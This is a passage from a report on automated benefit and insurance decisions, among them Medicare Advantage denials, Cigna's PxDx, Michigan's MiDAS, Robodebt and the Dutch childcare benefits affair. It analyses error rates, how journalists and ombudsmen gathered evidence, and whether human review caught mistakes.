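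|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term acute care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

Skilled nursing has by far the highest reversal rate, but insurers may make more mistakes on other types of care. They denied 12 of every 100 requests for skilled nursing and later reversed about two of those denials. They denied 65 of every 100 requests for a long-term acute care hospital and later reversed about eight.

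HHS OIG concluded that "some enrollees" had initially been refused care they needed. The reversals support this conclusion unless nearly all of them rested on new documents. Healthcare Dive reports that OIG's investigators acknowledged they could not tell from the data whether the denials were inappropriate.

### Michigan re-examined the cases nobody appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings that people had never challenged, which makes its figures unusually informative. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, looked for people who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud, and in some cases it issued the fraud finding without any human involvement. According to Government Technology, these included cases from as far back as 2007.

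The best-known figure comes from a first round of checks. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of the re-examined cases, or 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the same percentage.

The final results were lower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85 percent of them. The computer had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44 percent of those.

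A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the person a fraudster. The agency said that in most reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. The 85 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 85 percent of these people owed nothing.

Appeal results alone could not establish how many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state auditor found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Another 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 percent of the total, had already gone through appeals. If 92 percent of those appeals succeeded, the formula would put the share of all findings that were wrong anywhere from 7 to 99 percent. Including the agency's re-examination puts that share at about 72 percent.

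So the appealed cases overstated the problem in Michigan, but most of the people who did not appeal had also been wrongly accused. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time. This may be one reason so many wrongful accusations went unchallenged. Unchallenged denials could be correct much more often where patients understand their denial letters and can easily appeal.

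**Did the investigators reduce errors?** The drop from 85 to 44 percent does not prove that they did, because the agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator. Suppose the computer referred the more suspicious cases, so that 56 of every 100 people in that group had committed fraud, compared with 15 of every 100 in the other group. Investigators could then have approved every accusation without reading it, and the agency would still have reversed 44 percent of the accusations in their group and 85 percent in the other.

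The figures also leave out people whom investigators cleared, because those cases never became fraud findings. Suppose investigators received 100 cases, of which 30 involved fraud, and cleared 46 of the 70 innocent people. That would leave 54 fraud findings, 24 of them wrong, which is again 44 percent. In this version, the investigators would have spared most of the innocent people a wrong finding. We would need to know how many people they cleared to tell the two versions apart.

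It is also unclear how much the investigators did. The agency said the referrals were for "further review or action". An earlier announcement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), put the number of cases with "some level of staff involvement" at roughly 28,000, about 5,400 more than the agency later counted as referred to an investigator. If some cases moved from one group to the other, the comparison depends partly on how the agency defined the groups.

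That earlier announcement covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of those reversals, it had averaged people's quarterly wages. Michigan staff had therefore taken part in decisions based on the same kind of flawed calculation that Australian officers did by hand before Robodebt's online system took over. Even if the investigators removed many errors, nearly half of the accusations that remained were wrong.

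Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left these decisions to trained staff. It confirmed the change in a legal agreement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. People the system had accused later won a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024), which says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

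### Data that would answer the question

The most useful evidence would come from a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. Clinicians who did not know the original result would read each file and decide whether the insurer should have paid. They would judge each case twice, first on the documents available at the time and then with any that arrived later, to separate reviewers' mistakes from missing records.

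The sample does not need to be large. Suppose the clinicians read 400 unappealed Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 and found 120 of them wrong, or 30 percent. The margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Combined with the known reversals, this result would narrow the possible error rate for all denials from 9 to 98 percent down to about 32 to 40 percent.

To test whether human review reduces errors, an agency could send a random half of its flagged cases to a reviewer and let the software decide the rest, without acting on any of the results. Independent experts would then check the decisions in both halves. Random selection would remove the main problem with the Michigan comparison.

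The agency would also need to record how often reviewers departed from the software's result and whether they were right to do so. Two offices might each receive 1,000 proposed denials, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers in both might override 100, or 10 percent. If 90 of the overrides in the first office correct a wrong denial and 10 reverse a correct one, 120 decisions end up wrong. If only 20 overrides in the second office are justified and 80 are mistakes, 260 decisions end up wrong, more than the 200 the software would have gotten wrong alone.

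CMS is testing the collection of prior authorization figures by type of service and expects to require them from 2027, though KFF thinks they will take several years to become available. Those figures will make it possible to calculate the range for each service, but the range will stay wide if few people appeal.

Reading case files would reduce the uncertainty that reversal rates and error figures leave. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) compared insurers' decisions with Medicare's coverage rules, and McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that some denied requests had met those rules. According to LeadingAge, OIG now plans to review a sample of post-acute care case files in depth to examine how insurers handle these requests.

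## How journalists obtained the evidence

Journalists can't order an insurer to hand over case files, as an inspector general can, so the reporters who investigated these cases relied on insiders, families, lawyers and whatever records an agency would release. The evidence they obtained limited what they could prove about human review. For example, a table of completed cases can show how fast reviewers worked, and a patient's file can show what happened to that patient, but neither can show both.

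### Cigna's scorecards

The Cigna investigation began when a whistleblower upset about the company's practices contacted one of the reporters, according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Reader tips help ProPublica uncover dodgy insurance practices* (2023). ProPublica conducted the investigation with The Capitol Forum, a financial news service.

The reporters' main documents were the monthly scorecards on which Cigna tracked how quickly its medical directors cleared PxDx cases. Cigna sent these to the directors, not the public, so it had less reason to make its process look good than it would in a press statement. But the reporters relied on former Cigna doctors for the claim that all the cases counted were refusals. If the doctors were wrong and the count included claims that directors had decided to pay, the scorecards would still show that the directors worked hurriedly,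 but not that they refused 300,000 claims.

The doctors spoke anonymously because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements, so readers can't judge how recently they had used PxDx or on what terms they had left. Alan Muney, who developed the system and gave his name, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. He was defending the system as efficient, so he had little reason to exaggerate the lack of review. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna's motion to dismiss called the article "misleading and inflammatory" but relied on Muney's explanation of what PxDx was for. Ron Howrigon, another former executive who gave his name, had not helped develop PxDx, so his account is more useful for explaining why an insurer would want such a system than for showing what its doctors did.

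Once the reporters knew the system's internal name, PxDx, they could search for it. In the Hillman Foundation's *The Capitol Forum, ProPublica win April Sidney*, they describe finding a confidential Cigna slide deck online, which they presume a proud employee had posted. The deck included a calculation of how much Cigna would save by applying PxDx to a specific set of tests. It is evidence of a financial motive, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a claim.

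Nick van Terheyden's refusal letter linked the scorecards to a real patient, because the doctor who signed it also had the most PxDx cases. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects to the choice of his case, though it expresses little doubt that Cigna refuses claims it should pay.

The figures also covered only two months, and the reporters could not tell how many PxDx claims Cigna paid without sending them to a doctor. It is unclear whether they had their own copy of the spreadsheet, which would have let them ask a statistician to check it. The ProPublica article describes the spreadsheet as "viewed by the news organizations", while the reporters told the Hillman Foundation that they had been able to "obtain" the productivity reports.

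The reporters also described PxDx to regulators. Maryland's insurance administration replied that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. This opinion was based on the reporters' description and doesn't confirm that the description was accurate.

After publication, Cigna gave four examples of what it considered errors or omissions. It said the article had confused refusing payment with refusing care, claimed that doctors had incentives to refuse, suggested that Cigna kept billions in savings, and implied that PxDx covered every claim. ProPublica answered that the article did not make the first two assertions, that the "billions" came from a person who had developed PxDx, and that the article said explicitly that not all claims went through the system. Cigna did not dispute the 300,000 refusals or the 1.2 seconds in these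 objections, but it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing two years later.

The reporters had less evidence about other insurers. Muney said his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, but the company did not directly say whether it used one. The reporters had no scorecards from UnitedHealthcare.

### How STAT found people inside naviHealth

Casey Ross and Bob Herman started without a source inside the company. Herman recalled on An Arm and a Leg's *Son of Medicare* (2024) that in November 2022, someone who ran nursing homes complained to him about unpaid bills and mentioned that an algorithm allowed patients only 17 days. The reporters then read public comments to find people who knew about the denials. The Journalist's Resource says that lawyers who had complained in those comments helped them get confidential documents and put them in touch with intermediaries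 who knew patients.

Lawyers were useful because families rarely saw the algorithm's report. Christine Huberty, who gives free legal help to Medicare patients in Wisconsin, often found it only after filing a legal complaint. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, which reprints the series' four main articles, includes the case of Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. According to records Ross and Herman obtained, nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after that date, when she still couldn't put weight on the leg. Her stay cost almost $40,000, and in November a judge ordered full payment.

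The matching dates are suspicious, but a medical director who had never looked at the estimate might also have stopped payment that week. Medicare's outside contractor had sided with the insurer before the judge disagreed, so the result does not show how the insurer's own doctor reached the decision. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, citing privacy rules. The families who reached lawyers like Huberty had chosen to fight, so their cases are a poor guide to how often denials were wrong.

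The first article therefore had patients' records and court papers but no inside account of what managers told staff. It ended with a form where readers could share their experiences, and hundreds replied, including current and former naviHealth employees. Some supplied emails, training material and performance goals. The July 2023 article drew on interviews with five former employees, and the November article on three, of whom only Amber Lynch allowed the reporters to use her name. The reporters also watched a case manager run nH Predict for one patient. They saw what information the program required, but not how a medical director used its output.

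In the last article reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, a current employee said naviHealth's doctors refused certain types of nursing home request "all the time". A former employee who had been directly involved in the reviews agreed. Their accounts support each other, but neither knew the denial rate. naviHealth disputed their description and said it didn't know the rate either.

The same article, however, includes evidence that at least some of naviHealth's physicians could change the result when an experienced doctor pressed them. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, complained that these physicians often had little information about his patients, but he still often persuaded them to approve inpatient rehabilitation.

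### Dutch families, their lawyer and a memo

In the Netherlands, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws worked for years with a small group of parents represented by Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for clients of a childminding agency in Eindhoven. She could compare her clients' letters and see that the tax office was treating them as a group, while a parent who saw only her own repayment demand might assume she had made a mistake on the forms. The reporting brought the affair to national attention in September 2018.

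Letters and court papers could prove what the office had demanded from these families and what evidence it had rejected. They were less useful for judging the officials who checked applications for the risk model, because these families had come under suspicion through their agency rather than the model. Information from the office was also hard to get. In late 2019, some parents who had waited for their own files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

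In an internal memo of March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, concluded that the office had treated parents who used the Eindhoven agency wrongly and ought to compensate them. The memo became public only in 2020. It is stronger evidence of what the office knew than an anonymous interview given years later, because a named expert wrote it while the office was still defending its conduct. Palmen had in effect reviewed the office's treatment of these families, but she lacked the power to impose her conclusion. The memo doesn't show whether the officials handling individual applications shared her doubts.

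### Collecting accounts from many people

Australian reporters had a much larger group of affected people to draw on. From December 2016, newspapers published accounts by welfare recipients who disputed their Robodebt letters, and volunteers set up the #NotMyDebt campaign to collect such stories online. People who had never met described the same error, which made the department's method a more likely cause than isolated accidents.

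Reporters could use a person's own records to confirm that the department had averaged her income. For example, a student's payslips might cover only half the year, while the department's calculation gave her the same income in all 26 fortnights.

That comparison cannot show whether an official examined her case, because officers had averaged incomes by hand before the software did it. Staff could describe their part in the process, but the department could deny their accounts, as it did when the long-serving Centrelink worker gave one in January 2017.

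The campaign's collection of stories could not establish an error rate, because people who accepted their debts had little reason to submit one. The department could always call any single account untypical, but together the accounts could show that the same mistake kept happening to people in different jobs.

In aged care, some of the complaints came from the reviewers themselves. During 2026, assessors publicly objected to having to accept funding levels they considered too low. Unlike a Robodebt recipient, an assessor had met the applicant, entered the answers and seen the result. The department's own manual contained the ban on overrides, and the assessors' complaints added examples of how it affected particular people. But assessors who agreed with the tool had no reason to contact a journalist, and outsiders could not check an example without the applicant's medical details and assessment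 answers.

### What records requests produced

Patients can sometimes learn more than reporters can about how an insurer reviewed their claims. T. Christian Miller, the ProPublica editor who oversaw the Cigna article, told the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism that anyone can write to their insurer to request their claim file. The parents of Christopher McNaughton, who had severe ulcerative colitis, got his file from UnitedHealthcare through a lawsuit. It contained recordings of employees discussing his claim and laughing when the company denied it. Such recordings reveal far more than a denial letter about how staff handled a case, but they cover only that patient.

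Requests to public agencies have produced more information about rules and contracts than about individual reviews. Australia's health department released emails about ending the aged care override but blacked out most of the exchange about legal authority. The records that EFF obtained about Medicare's WISeR pilot contained no logs of clinical reviews.

The most successful request for a model concerned software that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated this software, which was separate from the Dutch system used for childcare benefits. The city had about 30,000 welfare recipients, and on average the 1,000 or so with the highest scores were investigated each year.

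Lighthouse sent requests to governments across Europe and took nearly two years to get the material. Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of variables, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model, which none of the dozens of other cities contacted had done. It refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising it instead. The city accidentally included thousands of real records, without names or postcodes, in the web file containing the charts. It asked Lighthouse to delete them. The journalists kept the records for the analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

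### Why access to the model was not enough

With the model, Lighthouse could test for bias by experiment instead of inferring it from a few cases. The model combined the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a recipient, into a score between 0 and 1. To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training records, marking everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other. They left all other details unchanged and scored both copies. Recipients marked as women were 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group as those marked as men. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be placed in that group as people with good Dutch.

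These experiments show how the model would score the people in the records, but the records were unrepresentative. They included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Lighthouse also could not test whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations, citing privacy. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, so this investigation led to much less dispute over the facts than ProPublica's or STAT's.

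Journalists could not learn from the model file what investigators did after receiving a name. When Rotterdam picked recipients at random, it found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 of every 100. Its internal evaluation rated the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means breaches were 50 percent more common among the people the model selected, about 32 of every 100 would have broken a rule and 68 would not. The model file would be the same whether careful investigators cleared all 68 or careless ones cut the benefits of 20 of them.

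Some flagged recipients had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Judging those checks would require the investigators' notes and records of their time and decisions. Even the withheld results would have shown only which recipients the city had labelled as breaking the rules, not whether anyone had considered their explanations. Cigna's scorecards, by contrast, showed how fast the reviewers worked, but the reporters could not use them to test how the software would handle a patient's claim.

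### How soon officials and courts responded

Some of this reporting led to official action within weeks. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) published their Cigna article on 25 March, and a House of Representatives committee asked Cigna for documents on 16 May, according to The Capitol Forum's *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System that Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* (2023).

| Reporting | Official inquiry or lawsuit | Time between them |
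|---|---|---|
| ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on Cigna, 25 March 2023 | House committee's request for documents, 16 May 2023 | 52 days |
| The same article | Class action in California, 24 July 2023 | Four months |
| STAT's first article on nH Predict, 13 March 2023 | Senate subcommittee investigation, under way by July 2023 | Less than four months |
| STAT's article on the 1 percent target, 14 November 2023 | Class action against UnitedHealth, November 2023 | Same month |
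| Press coverage of Robodebt, from December 2016 | Ombudsman's report, April 2017 | About four months |
| Trouw and RTL Nieuws, from September 2018 | Dutch parliamentary hearings, November 2020 | More than two years |

An article does not always cause the inquiry that follows it. The Dutch National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents in 2017, before the affair drew national attention. In Australia, the Ombudsman began examining the aged care tool in April 2026, after assessors had complained and a member of parliament had challenged the minister over it.

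The Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* credits the STAT series with prompting federal regulators to issue new rules. Medicare officials had proposed stricter coverage rules in December 2022, three months before the first article, so the series can't have prompted the original proposal, though it may have influenced the final rules or their enforcement. The series is more clearly linked to the Senate investigation, because the subcommittee took testimony from Gloria Bent, whose husband's care the reporters had also examined.

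The House committee asked Cigna for evidence that the reporters lacked, including how many PxDx refusals patients had appealed and how many of those Cigna had overturned. Without those figures, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where about 80 percent of appealed prior authorization denials were overturned. That rate is a weak substitute because those denials came before treatment, while PxDx refusals came after it. The committee also asked for every memo on whether PxDx was legal, which could help verify or refute an anonymous former official's claim that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

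The lawsuits did not at first add independent evidence. AIS Health's *News Briefs* (2023) reports that the July complaint against Cigna cited ProPublica's article for the 300,000 refusals and the average of 1.2 seconds per case. The article and the complaint are therefore a single source for these numbers, and a later news story that attributes them to "a lawsuit" still relies on the same Cigna records.

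## How ombudsmen, regulators and public inquiries tested the claims

Official investigators can demand records that journalists have to persuade insiders to share, but they can still miss the central problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in early 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended, and did not report that it was unlawful. A Royal Commission later found that government lawyers had warned about its legality in 2014.

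### What each investigator could demand

| Investigator | Getting evidence | Judging legality | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | Can compel documents and testimony | Can give an opinion that an agency broke the law | None, only recommendations |
| Royal Commission (Australia) | Can compel documents and question witnesses on oath | Can make findings, which don't bind a court | None, but can refer people for prosecution |
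| National Ombudsman (Netherlands) | Agencies must answer its questions | Asks whether an agency behaved properly | None, only recommendations |
| Data protection authority (Netherlands) | Can demand information and access to data | Decides whether an organisation broke data protection law | Fines |
| Parliamentary committee (Netherlands) | Can question witnesses on oath | Can criticise any branch of government but not decide individual cases | None |

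The Australian Ombudsman's power to compel documents matters only if the office uses it. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* quotes the Royal Commission's explanation that the Ombudsman Act has no penalty for ignoring a section 8 request, but that refusing a formal requirement without a reasonable excuse is an offence under section 36. During the Robodebt investigation, the Ombudsman's office only made requests.

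### The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt

Between November 2016 and January 2017, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about debts from the online system. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, focused on eight matters, including the accuracy of the debts, the ten per cent fee, the clarity of the letters and website, the difficulty of finding old payslips, and the department's training and planning. The eight did not include whether social security law allowed the department to prove a debt by averaging.

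On questions of service, Glenn did not always accept the department's account. A casual worker, Mr R, said that when he telephoned on 3 January 2017, staff told him to use the website. The department had no record of the call, but Glenn concluded that it had taken place. For another complainant, Ms C, a manual reassessment reduced the debt from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55, but a collection agency had already demanded the full amount.

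Glenn also criticised the project's managers for failing to see how much it mattered that people who responded no longer spoke to an officer, as they had in the manual stage.

His conclusion about accuracy was much weaker than it sounded. He was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made the decision, but added that missing information could affect the amount. If DHS had only the warehouse worker's annual income, a debt of A$5,850 could meet this standard even though she owed nothing.

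The department's 2015 pilot had given another reason for doubt. Its results included a low appeal rate, but the outcomes of those appeals showed that a low rate did not prove accuracy. According to a footnote in Glenn's report, internal reviewers had decided eight of the 45 appeals and changed the result in seven, mostly to correct slight miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to support an error rate.

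Glenn made eight recommendations. He wanted the department to reconsider some of the fees, put its helpline number on the first page of its letters and give vulnerable people more help. He also wanted it to use its legal powers to obtain records from an employer or bank when a person could not reasonably get them. He said the department should evaluate the system before expanding it and consider how to avoid recovering too much.

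The department made some changes before the report. On 6 January 2017, his office recommended adding the helpline number, and the department did so two weeks later. It also agreed to send the first letters by registered post.

Glenn treated averaging mainly as something the department had to explain. He recommended telling people that an averaged debt might be less accurate, especially if their income fluctuated. That warning might have helped Mr S, the security guard who confirmed his annual income without knowing how the software would use it. But if a person never replied, the warning would not have given the department evidence of what they had earned.

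Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not responded. If his own staff had examined such a sample, they would probably have found files where the only evidence of fortnightly income was an average.

### The missing legal advice

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the office's section 8 requests to the Department of Human Services covered legal advice, but the department withheld some documents and information.

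The Department of Social Services also withheld the warning its lawyers had given in 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. She left the 2014 advice out of the response to his first request. In the response to a second request, she made statements she knew were misleading, including one about what had followed her department's concerns in early 2015.

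Glenn had some reason to be suspicious even without the advice. His report cites a briefing to the Minister for Social Services dated 12 February 2015, the same month officials told ministers that the law would have to change. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), he told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the advice he received in 2017 and should have referred the department to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out.

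The department had also tried to shape the report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) describes evidence that senior officials "effectively co-wrote" it. One of them, Jason McNamara, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman. An agency can reasonably comment on a draft to correct factual mistakes, but this risks giving it a say in how the investigator describes its failings. McNamara's evidence establishes his intention, but doesn't by itself show that his suggestions caused the removal of the passage about legality.

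The Royal Commission held the Ombudsman's office partly responsible. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the Commission's finding that Glenn took none of the available steps to have the legal question resolved. The Commission said he could have published the draft text on legality even without resolving it. It concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" by helping the scheme's supporters deflect criticism. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, had used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

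The withheld advice would have shown Glenn that officials knew of the problem. He did not need it to ask whether an annual total could prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, because the Social Security Act and the department's own description of averaging already raised the question.

### What the Royal Commission could reach

The Royal Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information. The Commonwealth handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

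The Commission had records from inside government, so it could compare what ministers said in public with what officials had told them. For example, officials advised in February 2015 that the law would have to change, which contradicts ministers' later assurance that the system had not changed. The department would not have needed new legislation to continue its old practice. The comparison doesn't prove that every minister who spoke in 2017 knew about the earlier advice.

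Questioning witnesses mattered because documents often leave intentions unclear. A department's edits to a draft might or might not be honest corrections, but the Commission could ask McNamara what he was trying to achieve.

The Commission could also trace advice that never reached the people in charge. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says the Commission was alarmed that government lawyers had left advice in draft and failed to ensure that senior officials saw it. Someone who asked a department for its official legal position might never see such a draft.

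### Four Dutch investigations

In the Netherlands, investigators began with the clients of one childminding agency and ended up examining the whole state.

In *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017) investigated for the National Ombudsman the treatment of 232 families whose payments the benefits office had stopped in September 2014. The tax office later conceded that it should first have established whether the families were entitled to the benefit. Officials were involved, but they stopped the payments before anyone had completed the examination that could justify this.

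Stopping the payments could itself create a reason to demand money back. Nextens describes a case in which the office reclaimed a family's 2014 benefit because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that the family could not pay from September to December because the office had suddenly stopped the benefit.

The Ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation, but could not order either. A month after the report, an official sent the responsible minister a note about the legal consequences of apologising (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang*, 2017). The Ombudsman had to repeat the recommendation after the court ruling, when it covered 235 families.

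The data protection authority's 2020 investigation found that the risk model unlawfully used citizenship to select people, and that the fraud team searched for people by nationality. It also found that the tax office still had records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality in May 2018, Computable reported. The office should have erased these records in January 2014, because a Dutch citizen's second nationality has no bearing on childcare benefit.

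Unlike the Ombudsman, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could impose fines, but in 2020 its spokesperson said it lacked the staff to prepare one straight away. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023) dates the first fine, €2.75 million, to 7 December 2021. The authority imposed it on the Finance Minister for several violations, including storing dual nationalities until June 2020.

A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed on 12 April 2022. It concerned a register in which the tax office had recorded suspected and proven fraud by at least 244,273 people. Some entries were wrong, and the office had no legal basis for keeping the register. Staff consulted it when building risk models and deciding whether to impose penalties, so an unproven suspicion could influence an official's later judgement of the same person.

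In imposing this fine, the authority placed the blame well above the officials who handled individual cases. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it found years of negligence by the tax office, the ministry's senior officials and the minister. Because its remit was data protection, it could not penalise anyone for reclaiming an entire benefit over a small unpaid sum.

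A parliamentary committee began work on that wider question on 2 July 2020 and questioned ministers and officials under oath. On 17 December it published its report, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented Injustice", which concluded that many parents had never stood a chance and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the benefits office, as Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020) acknowledges.

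The criticism of the courts matters for judging human review because parents who appealed could reach a judge who was independent of the tax office, could read the file and could cancel the debt. But until 2019 the Council of State accepted the benefits office's all-or-nothing rule, so this more powerful reviewer did little for them.

In February 2024 a full parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), which covered fraud policy and public services beyond childcare benefit. The inquiry again found failures in parliament, the administration and the courts, which made it harder to attribute the officials' conduct to one benefits office or one piece of software.

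### A discretion that nobody exercised

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman returned to automated welfare decisions in 2025 and this time said plainly that two agencies had broken the law. Its report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, concerns people who lost unemployment benefits for repeatedly missing appointments or other compulsory tasks.

A decision-maker at Services Australia, which pays benefits, had to consider whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel the payment if there was none. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so the decision-maker also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate in the recipient's circumstances.

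The change could matter for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. An official might reject his excuse for being late and still decide that cancelling his payment was too harsh. But the software did not allow for that second decision, because it cancelled the payment automatically once the official recorded that he had no reasonable excuse. The decision-makers didn't consider whether cancellation was too harsh either.

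A person whose benefit was cancelled lost four weeks of payments. At the basic rate for someone with a partner, A$715.10 a fortnight, that was about A$1,430.

This failure is more deceptive than having no human in the process, because the file could show that an official had considered the person's excuse, perhaps carefully. Someone checking for human review would have to compare the official's task with the law to see that nobody had made the decision to cancel.

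The Ombudsman reports that 964 people lost their payments in this way before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision after the pause, although this should not have happened. Some cancellations might have been appropriate, so neither figure shows how many people would have kept their payments if an official had exercised the discretion.

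The employment department told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the law passed. In April 2021 it asked why the draft no longer included the word "must" and called a meeting about its questions "critically important". The employment department replied that no process changes were expected, and the Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia pursued the point. Later quality checks did not reveal the problem, because staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The Ombudsman could not confirm that the department's software tests checked the system against the law as well as its business rules.

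External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but waited until July to pause the cancellations. It did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman criticised the department for leaving job seekers to bear the risk in the meantime.

The employment department (DEWR) accepted all seven recommendations, including that it should not resume cancellations until its systems comply with the law. Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. The department said it was reviewing every affected decision and that the agencies were paying compensation. It also accepted the recommendations addressed to it in a second Ombudsman's report, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

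A review by the consultants Deloitte supported the Ombudsman's concerns. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and it found that the system's logic did not match the legislation. Deloitte later corrected some faulty footnotes and references in its report.

### Why the first investigators found less

Glenn's most damaging omission in 2017 was not asking whether the department's process was lawful. He chose to examine only whether the department ran it accurately and fairly. In 2025 the Ombudsman's office compared each step of the cancellation process with the law. In its 2026 report on aged care, it examined whether officials had legal authority to override the tool.

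Complaints also steer investigators towards problems that people can see. A recipient can report that a website crashed or that nobody accepted her bank statements. The job seekers whose payments stopped were unlikely to complain that an official had failed to use a discretion they had never heard of. People who had moved and never received a Robodebt letter might not complain until a debt collector found them.

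Later investigators had advantages besides stronger powers. The Federal Court had already declared an averaged debt unlawful by the time the Royal Commission began, so the Commission could concentrate on who had known and what they had done about it. In the jobseeker case, the employment department told the Ombudsman about the possible illegality before he began investigating. His 2025 report is therefore good evidence that his office could analyse an unlawful process, but weaker evidence that it could discover one that an agency was hiding.

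US Senate staff obtained internal records from Medicare Advantage insurers but still could not establish how much automation contributed to denials.

Brookes reports in *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* that Australia's Parliament has since passed a law requiring agencies to cooperate with the Ombudsman and hand over documents. The law followed the Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman and for new powers to gather information, including remote access to agencies' records. A duty to assist may not deter an official who is prepared to mislead an investigator, but remote access could let the investigator look for the legal advice without relying on that official.

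## What litigants could and could not prove

Unlike an ombudsman, a court or tribunal can cancel a debt or order an insurer to pay. But they decide only the disputes people bring to them, and an agency or insurer can often end a dispute by giving the claimant what she asked for. Lawsuits over these systems have therefore produced few rulings on whether anyone examined the cases.

### Tribunal decisions that changed one debt at a time

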